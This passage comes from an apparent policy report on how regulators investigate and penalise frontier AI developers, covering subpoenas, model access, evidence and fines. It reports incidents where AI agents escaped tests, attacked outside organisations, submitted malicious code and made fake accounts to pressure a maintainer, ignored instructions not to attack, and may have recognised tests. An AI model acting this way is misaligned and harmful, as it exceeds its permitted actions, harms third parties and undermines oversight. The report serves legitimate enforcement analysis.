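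In New York, the Attorney General can issue subpoenas under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which covers repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. A single unreported incident may meet this standard, because the statute counts conduct as repeated if it affects more than one person. The Department of Financial Services has its own subpoena power, designed for banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority under the RAISE Act as broad and says the department may seek a lead role in AI, as it did in cybersecurity. A developer could still dispute whether the department's older subpoena power extends to the new law.

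#### The test in court

If a company refuses to comply, a court decides whether the subpoena is valid. Under the usual test, from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the agency must have authority to make the inquiry, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission demand for reports from salt producers. It compared the agency to a grand jury, which may investigate merely on suspicion or because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court adopted the same test for subpoenas under section 11180. New York's highest court set a slightly stricter test in *Myerson v. Lentini Brothers* (1973), which requires an agency to show its authority, the relevance of the material and some basis for the investigation.

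The state does not have to prove a violation at this stage, or even show that one is likely. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face break-in was not a critical safety incident under SB 53, but that would not normally defeat a subpoena, since the Attorney General needs the logs to find out whether the agents deceived their developer. A court should readily enforce a demand for those logs, the test's network settings, the framework then in force and the messages of the staff who ran the test, but it might not enforce a demand for every document about safety since the company's founding.

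#### The usual objections

Companies most often object that a subpoena is too broad. The two sides usually settle this by negotiating which employees' files the company will search, what period the search will cover and which search terms it will use. An investigator who agrees to a search of email only may miss a decision that staff made in a chat channel.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, so a company cannot hide a server log by sending it to its lawyers. Reports on the causes of an incident are harder to classify, because companies often hire investigators through a law firm to claim protection. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over such a report on a data breach, finding that it would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons anyway.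 A frontier developer would have the same difficulty claiming protection if its framework promised a review after every incident.

Trade secrets rarely justify refusing to hand over any material at all. The parties or the court can restrict who sees it, and section 11183 of the Government Code makes it a crime for a California official to disclose confidential business information obtained by subpoena without authorisation. Model weights may need stricter protection, because a single leak would do permanent damage. An investigator can often avoid this problem by asking for records about a model instead of the model itself.

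#### Challenging a state subpoena in federal court

On 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* allowed some recipients of state subpoenas to challenge them in federal court sooner. New Jersey's Attorney General had demanded 28 categories of documents from a religious nonprofit, including the names, addresses and employers of most of its donors. The lower federal courts dismissed the nonprofit's challenge because no state court had yet ordered it to comply. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, according to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026). It held that the demand burdened the nonprofit's freedom of association from the moment the state made it, and that promises of confidentiality did not remove the injury.

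The Court did not decide whether the subpoena itself was valid, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges* stresses. Law firms still expect the ruling to help their clients. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026), in *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, advise recipients to use it as leverage to narrow a state's demands. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) describes it as a tool against other investigative demands too, especially those that burden speech or association.

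The ruling should matter less to a frontier developer than this advice suggests. Server logs and test results do not reveal anyone's political or religious associations, so a company challenging a demand for them would have to identify some other constitutional injury. It would have a better argument if the state asked for records of its dealings with advocacy groups, trade associations or political committees. The state can leave those records out of its first subpoena, because it rarely needs them to prove that a company broke its framework. If it does need them, requesting them in a separate subpoena would keep a dispute over them from delaying the rest of the investigation.

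#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency had begun investigating that summer and reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

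The FTC can investigate whether a company misled consumers about its safeguards, or caused them substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. It does not need to show that an escape was a critical safety incident or that the company is a large frontier developer. But it has to connect the company's conduct to consumers, which is harder when an unreleased model attacks another company.

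### Sworn testimony

Documents often don't show why somebody made a decision or who knew about it. An email may show that an engineer left a network connection open, but not whether a manager knew. California's Attorney General can summon witnesses and question them under oath, using the same provisions that allow subpoenas for documents, and a witness who lies commits perjury. Individuals can refuse to give answers that might incriminate them, but companies have no such right. New York's Attorney General can also take testimony but generally can't summon individuals from outside the state, which is a handicap when most of the relevant staff live in California.

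The FTC moved on to demanding testimony within weeks. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies had received demands.

Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act do not give the Commission the power to summon witnesses. It has to put its questions to the provider, whose lawyers can draft the answers. If an answer is vague, officials can send another request, but they cannot press an engineer about it in person.

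### Examining the model itself

The Commission has its greatest advantage over American enforcers in access to models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks. Its detailed rules, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* dates to 10 August 2026, set out several forms of access in Article 2:

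- Through an application programming interface (API), testers send the model inputs and read its outputs, much as a business customer does.
- Internal access is not defined, but it presumably covers versions and tools that the provider reserves for its own staff.
- Source code can show how the provider's monitoring and safeguards work, including whether a safeguard that the company described exists.
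- With the weights, testers can study the model's internal workings or retrain it to see whether it has hidden abilities.
- Access to the hosting infrastructure lets them examine the computers on which the model runs and how the provider has isolated them.
- Testers can also inspect and change the system's state during an interaction, which helps them find out what drives the model's behaviour.

The European Commission may demand all the access to a model that the provider's own employees have. It must specify the means, conditions and deadline in a decision, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It can also set minimum speeds and volumes, since a serious evaluation may need many thousands of runs. The provider must remove technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation. For example, an automatic block on dangerous requests could stop testers from finding out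 what the model can do without the block.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's tests, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could read the questions and train the model to handle them, or prepare its defence around them. But without logs, the provider may find it hard to reproduce a test it wants to dispute, which makes its later access to the case file more important. Logs also help to detect theft, so switching them off while outsiders have access to the weights creates a security risk. The Commission could reduce that risk by keeping secure logs itself.

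Full access can show the Commission what a model can do and perhaps whether it would attempt a similar escape again, but not what happened in July. To establish how the agents got out and what the staff knew, investigators need the original logs, settings and messages. They also need the version of the model that OpenAI ran at the time, which the company may have changed or deleted.

#### Independent experts

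The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, a standing list or public procurement, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When assessing an expert's independence, it must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with any provider, and any contracts the expert has had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, stay independent throughout the appointment and follow security protocols. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if serious doubts arise.

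Relatively few people can evaluate a frontier model well, and many of them have worked for the companies that build them. The rules sensibly require the Commission to weigh past contracts without automatically excluding everyone who has had one. However, this lets a company facing a fine challenge the evaluation by questioning the evaluator's independence. The scientific panel's 60 independent experts may be a safer choice for a contested case.

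#### Access in the United States

California's SB 53 has no counterpart to Article 92. The Attorney General could try to subpoena a copy of the weights, but would then need the hardware to run the model and the security to protect it. A subpoena is also poorly suited to getting a working account on the company's own systems, because it compels a company to produce things that already exist, not to provide a service. Once the state has sued, California's discovery rules let it inspect, copy, test or sample electronically stored information, and a judge can settle disputes about the conditions. RAISE Act 2.0 would give New York's regulators more authority to scrutinise model development before any lawsuit, according to StateScoop.

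### When a company refuses

An American agency cannot itself punish a company for refusing an investigative demand. In California, the Attorney General asks the superior court to order compliance, and the company can raise its objections there. If the company loses and still refuses, the court can hold it in contempt and fine it up to $1,000 for each act, which is negligible for a company with revenue above $500 million. Executives would take the threat of jail more seriously, since a judge can jail a person who is able to comply until that person does so.

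New York's process is similar, but its fines can be larger. The penalty for ignoring the subpoena itself is at most $50 plus any damages, but a judge can impose daily fines on anyone who disobeys a court order to comply. In 2022, a New York judge fined Donald Trump $10,000 a day for failing to comply with a subpoena from the state's Attorney General, for a total of $110,000. The FTC also has to ask a court to enforce its demands, though it uses the federal courts.

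The Commission can impose a fine without going to court first. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the same maximum fine for refusing a request for information, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model as for breaching the safety duties. The maximum is €600 million for a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion.

| Authority | What it can demand before a lawsuit or formal proceedings | First step after a refusal | Possible sanction |
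|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of 15 attorneys general, by letter | Nothing binding | Each state can issue a subpoena under its own law | None for ignoring the letter itself |
| California Attorney General | Documents, written answers, sworn testimony | Petition to the superior court | Contempt: up to $1,000 per act, or jail until compliance |
| New York Attorney General | Documents, sworn testimony | Motion to the state's trial court | Contempt, including daily fines |
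| FTC | Documents, written answers, sworn testimony | Petition to a federal court | Contempt |
| European Commission | Documents, written answers, access to the model | Usually a second request, for information | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The threat of a fine gives a company a strong reason to answer the Commission, but it does less to ensure that the answer is complete. The Commission may not know that a document is missing, and it can't question the people who wrote it. An American investigator who doubts a company's answer can question its staff under oath about what other records exist, although a determined company can first fight this in court for months.

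## Evidence and support for the lawyers who bring the case

Investigators who have obtained a company's records still have to turn them into evidence that persuades a judge. The state's lawyers may have to prove what the model did, what the company knew and did about it, and what the company told the public or the state. They need all three to show that a company hid a critical safety incident, but only the last to show that a transparency report came out late.

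| What the state has to prove | Records that can prove it | How the records disappear |
|---|---|---|
| What the model did | Transcripts of its actions and written reasoning, network logs, the exact version of the model and its settings | The company deletes old logs, or changes or withdraws the model |
| What the company knew and did | Test results, monitoring alerts, internal messages, release approvals | Chat apps delete messages automatically |
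| What the company told others | Each version of the safety framework, transparency and incident reports, executives' public statements | The company overwrites a web page |

Records from separate systems can confirm one another. For example, a network log can show whether the commands in an agent's transcript sent data out of the system. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident in which agents acted against real people and organisations over the open internet. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems and then traced them to the agents.

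To prove what a company knew, lawyers largely need to establish when it knew it. OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity on 19 July 2026 and connected it to the attack on Hugging Face the next day, according to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied, the two sides could have argued about which day it started. Staff messages from 19 July would help show whether the company already had grounds for a reasonable belief.

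The company's incident report is also evidence of what it knew. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act allows a developer to file an amended report when it learns more. The state's lawyers should compare the original and amended reports, since the differences may show what the company learned in between or what it first left out.

### Preserving the records

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to keep its logs or old versions of its models. The five-year retention rule in both laws covers only text that a company redacts from a published document. The first version of the RAISE Act would have made developers keep test results while a model was deployed and for five years afterward, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The final Act has no such rule. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks signatories to keep records of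 a serious incident for at least five years.

Otherwise companies largely choose how long to keep their records, and they can erase logs within weeks. OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge, hearing copyright claims by the New York Times and others, ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have erased. OpenAI objected that this harmed its users' privacy. Its duty to keep new logs ended that September. Developers can also delete models. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model that it releases or uses significantly inside the company, but developers also produce many intermediate versions that such a promise would not cover.

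A company that expects a lawsuit must suspend routine deletion of records, but a court order is safer because it specifies what the company has to keep. California courts can also authorise discovery before a lawsuit to preserve evidence, but not to help someone find out whether they have a case.

An order to preserve only the records of known incidents may miss the most important ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, it noticed that the search had missed a set of tests with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of one of its models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.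 A July order limited to the three known incidents would not have protected the records of the fourth.

For an agent that escapes from a test, an order should cover at least:

- the weights of the exact version, with its instructions, tools and settings, and a record of which safeguards were on
- complete transcripts from every agent involved, with the full written reasoning
- the summaries that agents write for themselves during long tasks, because an agent then continues from the summary and not from the original text
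- network, access and monitoring logs
- staff messages, including those in apps that delete them automatically
- drafts and approvals of anything the company published or reported about the event

Other organisations will hold some of this evidence. A single outside partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and AISI ran the test in the British incident. An order against the developer alone would not cover the partner's configuration files, which may show how the agents came to be connected to the internet.

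### Why a replay is not a recording

If the logs are missing or leave a question unanswered, investigators can put the same model in the same situation again. This gives them new evidence about the model rather than a copy of the event. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point can diverge, and in a task of several hundred steps an early difference can change the outcome. The websites and servers the agent used will also have changed, and the company may no longer have the model.

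*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a harmless case in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, which lost money. Months later, with improved models and better oversight, the shop did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. A court could not determine from either later run what caused the first loss.

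#### Counting the replays

Investigators therefore have to repeat a replay many times and count the escapes. Suppose they start the model 200 times from the moment before an escape, and it escapes in 3 runs. The observed rate is 1.5 per cent, but the true rate, which the observed rate would approach as the number of runs grew, may be different. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, here roughly 0.3 to 4.3 per cent. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, investigators would see three or more escapes in 200 runs only about 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were at the top, they would see three or fewer equally rarely.

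If the model never escapes in 200 runs, its true escape rate may still be above zero. When the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no escapes is (1 − *r*)<sup>200</sup>. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 1.5 per cent, so the result is compatible with any rate up to roughly that level. At 1.5 per cent, a company that ran the same test 10,000 times would expect 150 escapes.

Three escapes in 200 runs help the state to argue that the company could have foreseen the event. At a true rate of 1.5 per cent, a developer that had run the scenario 200 times beforehand would have had a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one escape. With 50 runs the chance would have been only 53 per cent, so a developer could have tested in good faith and seen none. Investigators also know, with hindsight, which scenario to test. Only the company's own records can prove that it actually discovered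 the problem.

Finding no escapes in 200 tests would suggest that the behaviour was rare, which would support a company's claim that ordinary testing could have missed it. But that claim is weak if the company runs thousands of such tests.

Neither result establishes what happened in the original event. If reliable logs show an escape, 200 replays without one do not refute them. If the logs are missing, three escapes in 200 replays are not enough on their own to make it more likely than not that the model escaped on the day in question. But they do rebut the defence that the model was incapable of escaping, and this may be enough to win a case in which the state also has other evidence, such as records of traffic from the company's servers to the victim.

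#### AISI's replay of its own incident

In the most serious run of AISI's test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI wrote in its first technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that its targets were real. AISI could not settle this from the logs alone, so it tried a replay.

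Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, resumed the task from a summary of the original transcript, using software that imitated responses from the internet. They edited the summary to test whether changing the information available to the model changed its behaviour. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 3 to 31 per cent.

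If lawyers ask a model why it did something, a court should not treat the answer as a confession, because it may be a poor guide to the model's conduct. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 separately, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person, yet it continued the attack when they resumed the task from the same summary.

The rate also depends heavily on the set-up. In the original test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. These figures measure different conduct in different situations, so a lawyer who quoted only the second would mislead the court about the original test.

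A model may also behave differently if it recognises a simulation, so the researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay. In the 100 scenarios, newer Anthropic models attacked less than Mythos 5 but more often suspected that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers could not tell how much the models themselves had improved. A developer that cites good results from its latest model in its defence should expect the objection that the model may have recognised the test.

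### Referral files and technical declarations

Investigators should organise a referral file with a heading for each element of the violation that the state has to prove. Under each heading, the file should identify the supporting records, a witness who can explain them, any contrary evidence and whatever is still missing. The lawyers also need a chronology and the date the limitation period ends.

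The developer will find the weak points in the case, so the file should address them. The RAISE Act expressly lets the developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for any harm. In Anthropic's four incidents, a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, so a company in that position could blame its testing partner. In such a case, the file should establish who set up the connection and who was supposed to check it.

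Under SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, California officials who pass reports on "shall strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. New York's office "may consider" such risks but does not have to. Neither rule forbids a referral, but California officials should record that they weighed these risks, so that the company cannot later claim they didn't.

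After the referral, the agency's technical staff help the lawyers draft document requests and check the company's claims. They may also write declarations, which are statements signed under penalty of perjury. The state may need a declaration early, for example to persuade a judge to enforce a subpoena or grant an urgent injunction. A good declaration separates what its author saw in the records from what the author inferred.

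The agency should choose its expert witnesses carefully, because they have to explain the basis of their opinions and the developer's lawyers can usually obtain the material behind those opinions. The work of an adviser who never testifies generally stays confidential, so an agency with enough staff should use different people to testify and to advise.

### Expert witnesses

An expert may give opinions in court only if the judge first finds those opinions reliable enough to admit. Federal judges follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They consider whether the expert's method can be tested and has been, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it produces errors, what standards control its use and whether the field generally accepts it.

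California's courts follow *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) when deciding whether to admit expert opinion. Sargon, a small maker of dental implants, said it would have become a market leader if the university had carried out a clinical trial properly. Its expert put the lost profits at between $200 million and more than $1 billion by comparing Sargon with the largest companies in the industry. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the opinion as speculative. Under *Sargon*, judges must reject an opinion if the expert could not reasonably rely on the material behind it or if that material does not support the conclusion. California also requires new scientific techniques to be generally accepted among specialists, and New York applies a similar test.

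Replay evidence has a good chance of being admitted if the expert does not claim too much. A count of escapes has a margin of error, and the other side can repeat the test. An explanation of why the model escaped is easier to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which favours completing tasks led Mythos 5 to produce invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. But they call their evidence relatively indirect, because they lacked information about the training. A judge applying *Sargon* could admit the count and exclude the explanation, unless the state obtained training records that supported it.

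The expert should fix the number of runs, or a rule for stopping, before starting. Otherwise either side could continue until the result suited it. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an open-source tool that stops a test once the estimates are precise or stable enough, and another that helps evaluators check their interpretation against the transcript. These checks are important because researchers often use software to sort the transcripts, and its mistakes will distort the count.

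Companies will face the same questions about their own evidence. In its wider search, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but is little evidence of how many others it could have missed. A search that catches half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time.

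### Chain of custody

The state must be able to show that nobody has altered a record since investigators collected it. Investigators therefore document the chain of custody, meaning who copied each item, when, and who has held it since. For a digital file, they also compute a hash, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. An expert can compare hashes to confirm that the weights used in a replay are the ones the company preserved. Someone who knows how the company ran the model will still have to explain whether it preserved the right version.

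The European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755 requires companies to sign the documents they send electronically. It also treats a document as not received if it contains malware, which causes difficulty when the evidence is attack code that an agent wrote. The sender gets a chance to correct the problem, but should agree on a safe delivery method in advance.

### Trade secrets and dangerous information

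Disclosing evidence can harm the company if a rival reads its trade secrets, or the public if almost anyone reads working attack code. American courts have long experience with trade secrets. A protective order can restrict the most sensitive documents to outside lawyers and experts, or keep source code on a computer with no network connection.

Secrecy is harder to obtain once a document becomes part of the court record, which is normally open to the public. In California, a party that wants to seal a record has to show an overriding interest and ask for no more secrecy than it needs. Public safety should justify sealing attack code, but probably not the whole transcript in which it appears. AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers at each organisation read the full transcripts of the British incident, while a larger group worked from redacted copies. A judge could adopt a similar compromise.

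### The company's reply and access to the file in the EU

Articles 7 to 9 of Regulation 2026/1755 show one way to let a company answer the evidence without exposing other people's secrets. A provider cannot see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document mentioned in them, with confidential passages removed. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has named in advance can read the rest of the file, generally without redactions. They must not pass on what they read. The Commission can require them to read the file at the Commission's premises, and they must tell the Commission if they go to work for the provider or a competitor within three years after the investigation ends.

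Under Article 9, the Commission can require whoever supplied a document to justify each claim of secrecy and provide a redacted version. If they don't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If it rejects a claim, it must give them a week to object before disclosing anything.

Article 7 requires the provider's reply to be correct, complete and not misleading. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late, but a provider can ask for an extension before the deadline. A provider that wants to repeat the Commission's tests may well need more than the minimum 21 days. It can attach its results as an annex, which does not count towards the 50-page limit, but it must fit its argument about them into the reply itself.

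These rules protect the secrets of rivals and outside evaluators while letting someone on the provider's side check the evidence. They suit technical evidence less well, because an outside expert who reads a confidential evaluation cannot discuss it with the provider's engineers, who know the model best. The provider also has no right to see internal documents of the Commission or its scientific panel. If the Commission relied on 3 escapes in 200 runs, the regulation does not make clear whether the 200 transcripts would be evidence on the file or internal documents. The Commission should treat them all as evidence so that the provider can check the claimed rate.

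The disclosure rules are also poorly suited to dangerous information. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside experts, but to do so it must weigh the provider's right to be heard against harm to whoever supplied the document. The test does not mention harm to the public. For attack code, the Commission would probably have to rely on supervised reading at its own premises.

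## How large a maximum penalty must be to deter

A state can win its case and still not change how companies behave if breaking the law earns them more than the penalty costs. Legislators set the maximum penalty in advance, in the statute.

### The theory of deterrence

Most economic work on penalties builds on Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Let *G* be a company's gain from a breach, *p* the probability that an authority catches and penalises it, and *F* the penalty. If the company cares only about expected profit, Becker's assumption implies that the penalty deters the breach when *p* × *F* is at least *G*, so *F* must be at least *G* / *p*.

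Suppose a developer gains $50 million by skipping an assessment that its safety framework requires, because it can then release a model ahead of a rival. If *p*, the probability that it is penalised, is 0.25, the penalty must be at least $200 million. A $50 million penalty would be too low, because the company would escape it three times out of four.

SB 53's maximum of $1 million gives an expected penalty of $250,000 for a single violation. Even if the state caught every breach, the company would keep $49 million. The RAISE Act's $3 million for a later violation raises the expected penalty only to $750,000. The EU's maximum of €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover gives an expected €150 million. If a euro is worth about a dollar, that maximum would deter the breach even if *p* fell to about 8 per cent.

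California's maximum penalty can still deter breaches that gain a company up to $250,000. Once a company has assessed a model, it saves little by not publishing the transparency report, so the maximum may be high enough to deter that breach. It is much too low to deter a company from skipping a test that would delay a release.

The probability *p* combines several steps. If the state notices half of all breaches, sues in 70 per cent of those cases and wins 70 per cent of its lawsuits, *p* is about 0.25. Delay weakens the penalty further. If a company could earn 10 per cent a year on its money, a penalty paid in five years' time would have to be about $322 million to deter it as much as $200 million paid today.

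The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell base the penalty on the harm instead of the gain. If skipping the assessment adds a 1 per cent chance of $10 billion in damage, the expected harm is $100 million and the penalty should be $400 million at the same *p*. A company would then skip the assessment only if it gained more than the expected harm. This approach suits conduct that sometimes does society more good than harm, but legislators who want to stop the conduct altogether would do better with the gain-based rule.

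### How the caps came down

California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, tied the maximum penalty to the cost of the computing used to train the model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), this was 10 per cent of that cost for a first offence and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, a developer would have faced up to $100 million for a first offence and up to $300 million for a later one.

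These penalties applied only if the model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, so skipping an assessment would not normally have triggered them. Training cost is also only a rough guide to what a company gains, because a model that was cheap to train can still be very profitable.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. His veto message still called for "severe consequences for bad actors". SB 53 originally had several tiers of penalties, up to $10 million. Legislators replaced them with the single $1 million cap in September 2025, one of several changes that the Assembly committee says they made to address opponents' concerns. Even so, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations called $1 million excessive for what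 might be a paperwork error. They asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct a violation.

New York cut its maximum penalties tenfold as part of a wider deal. Governor Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise copied much of California's law and removed a ban on releasing a model that the developer had found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The lower penalties therefore enforce a less demanding law, which partly justifies the cut.

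The reasons on record for both cuts concern fairness to developers and consistency between states, and include no estimate of what a breach is worth or how often the state would detect one. But even the original caps would not have deterred the $50 million breach.

| Penalty | Maximum for one violation | Largest gain it deters if *p* is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $250,000 |
| RAISE Act, first / later violation | $1 million / $3 million | $250,000 / $750,000 |
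| RAISE Act as first passed, first / later violation | $10 million / $30 million | $2.5 million / $7.5 million |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), $1 billion of training compute, first / later offence | $100 million / $300 million | $25 million / $75 million |
| EU AI Act, €20 billion turnover | €600 million | €150 million |

The EU's maximum fine is a percentage of turnover, so it rises with a company's size. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, above €9 billion. The EU allows higher percentages under its privacy law (4 per cent) and its law on online platforms (6 per cent). But turnover is also only a rough measure of what a company gains from a breach. Alphabet's advertising revenue counts towards its maximum, so it could face a far larger fine than a company that sells only AI, even if both gained the same amount.

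### Whether a capped fine is only a business cost

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so critics can argue that it will treat SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty as a fee for breaking the law. This argument assumes that a breach leads to only one penalty, that the company loses nothing else by getting caught, that it can pay and carry on as before, and that its managers care only about its profit.

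The first assumption may be wrong, because both state laws set their caps per violation. Reaching $200 million would take 200 violations in California, and 68 in New York if every violation after the first counted at the higher rate. SB 53 does not specify whether skipping an assessment for 200 days is one violation or 200. New York's legislators set a daily rate for filing failures but not for the violations that carry larger penalties, which suggests that they did not want courts to count those violations by the day.

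Reputation matters for the second assumption. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues describe reputational damage as a potentially powerful deterrent for public companies in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014). The size of the damage seems to depend on whom the company has wronged. Karpoff, Lee and Martin estimated in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008) that companies caught misstating their accounts lost over 7.5 times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005) that polluters' losses in market value were about as large as their legal penalties, so there was little sign of a separate reputational loss.

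This is probably because investors and customers punish a company more for deceiving them than for harming strangers. If so, a developer that misleads its business customers about safety could lose far more than $1 million, while one that quietly exposes the public to a risk might lose little beyond the penalty.

A court order can make the third assumption false. If the developer gained its $50 million by releasing a model a month early, an order to withdraw the model for a month could remove most of the gain. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model under the AI Act, and SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General seek an injunction. SB 53's penalty section provides only a civil penalty, so the Attorney General would probably have to seek an order under another law.

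The fourth assumption can fail in either direction. Some managers obey the law because it is the law, or because they fear for their own careers. Others may care more about this year's bonus than about a fine the company might pay long after they have left, so even a penalty that matched the company's gain might not deter them.

The critics' argument is therefore right for a single, costly duty that a company can neglect without deceiving its customers, but less convincing for a public lie or a long series of violations.

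### Evidence that fines change conduct

Even small fines can have large effects. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied 217 large pulp and paper mills in 23 American jurisdictions, using monthly records of two common water pollutants from 1988 to 1996. The mills committed 423 violations, and regulators issued 24 fines averaging $48,000. Shimshack and Ward estimated how a recent fine changed the probability of further violations in the same state, adjusting for inspections, production, local conditions and lasting differences between mills.

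In the year after an additional fine, the violation rate across the state fell by about two-thirds. Other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation: once it had fined one mill, the others took the threat of a fine more seriously. The effect on the other mills fell to about 27 per cent in the second year. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect.

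The size of the fine made less difference. A fine 1 per cent larger reduced violations by 0.11 per cent. If that relationship held over a much wider range, a fine ten times as large would reduce them by only about a fifth. *Enforcement and over-compliance*, another paper by Shimshack and Ward, found that many plants already below their legal limits cut discharges further when regulators issued fines, even to other plants.

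The first penalty under SB 53 could have a similar effect on other frontier developers, since it would show that the Attorney General is willing to sue. But the mills reported their own emissions every month, so regulators already knew about most violations and the mills were unsure only about the punishment. A developer that skips an internal assessment may leave nothing for the state to notice. It probably also gains far more from an early release than a mill gains from a month of excess pollution.

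Those results concern the fines that regulators issued, not the legal maximum. Shimshack and Ward cite a 2002 study by Stafford, which found that violations of hazardous waste rules fell after the maximum penalty rose.

Reviews of the wider research are less encouraging. Simpson and colleagues found 265 eligible studies of legal measures against corporate crime. Punitive sanctions tended to deter, but few effects were statistically significant. Studies with weaker designs, such as those without control variables, tended to report stronger effects, so poor methods may explain some of the apparent deterrence.

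*What Works?* (Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies. Among single measures, only regulatory policy, a category that includes inspections, significantly reduced offending by companies. That result varied between types of study. Combinations of measures reduced offending more consistently.

The reviews may understate the effect of fines. Earlier environmental studies measured only how the punished plant responded. If a fine improves conduct across an industry, comparing punished and unpunished companies will miss most of the benefit. Still, the evidence gives California more reason to combine penalties with inspections and other measures than to rely on a higher cap alone. None of these studies covers AI companies.

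### Harm beyond a company's ability to pay

A catastrophe could cause more damage than the company responsible is worth. Suppose a company with $5 billion in assets runs a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can lose no more than its $5 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million.

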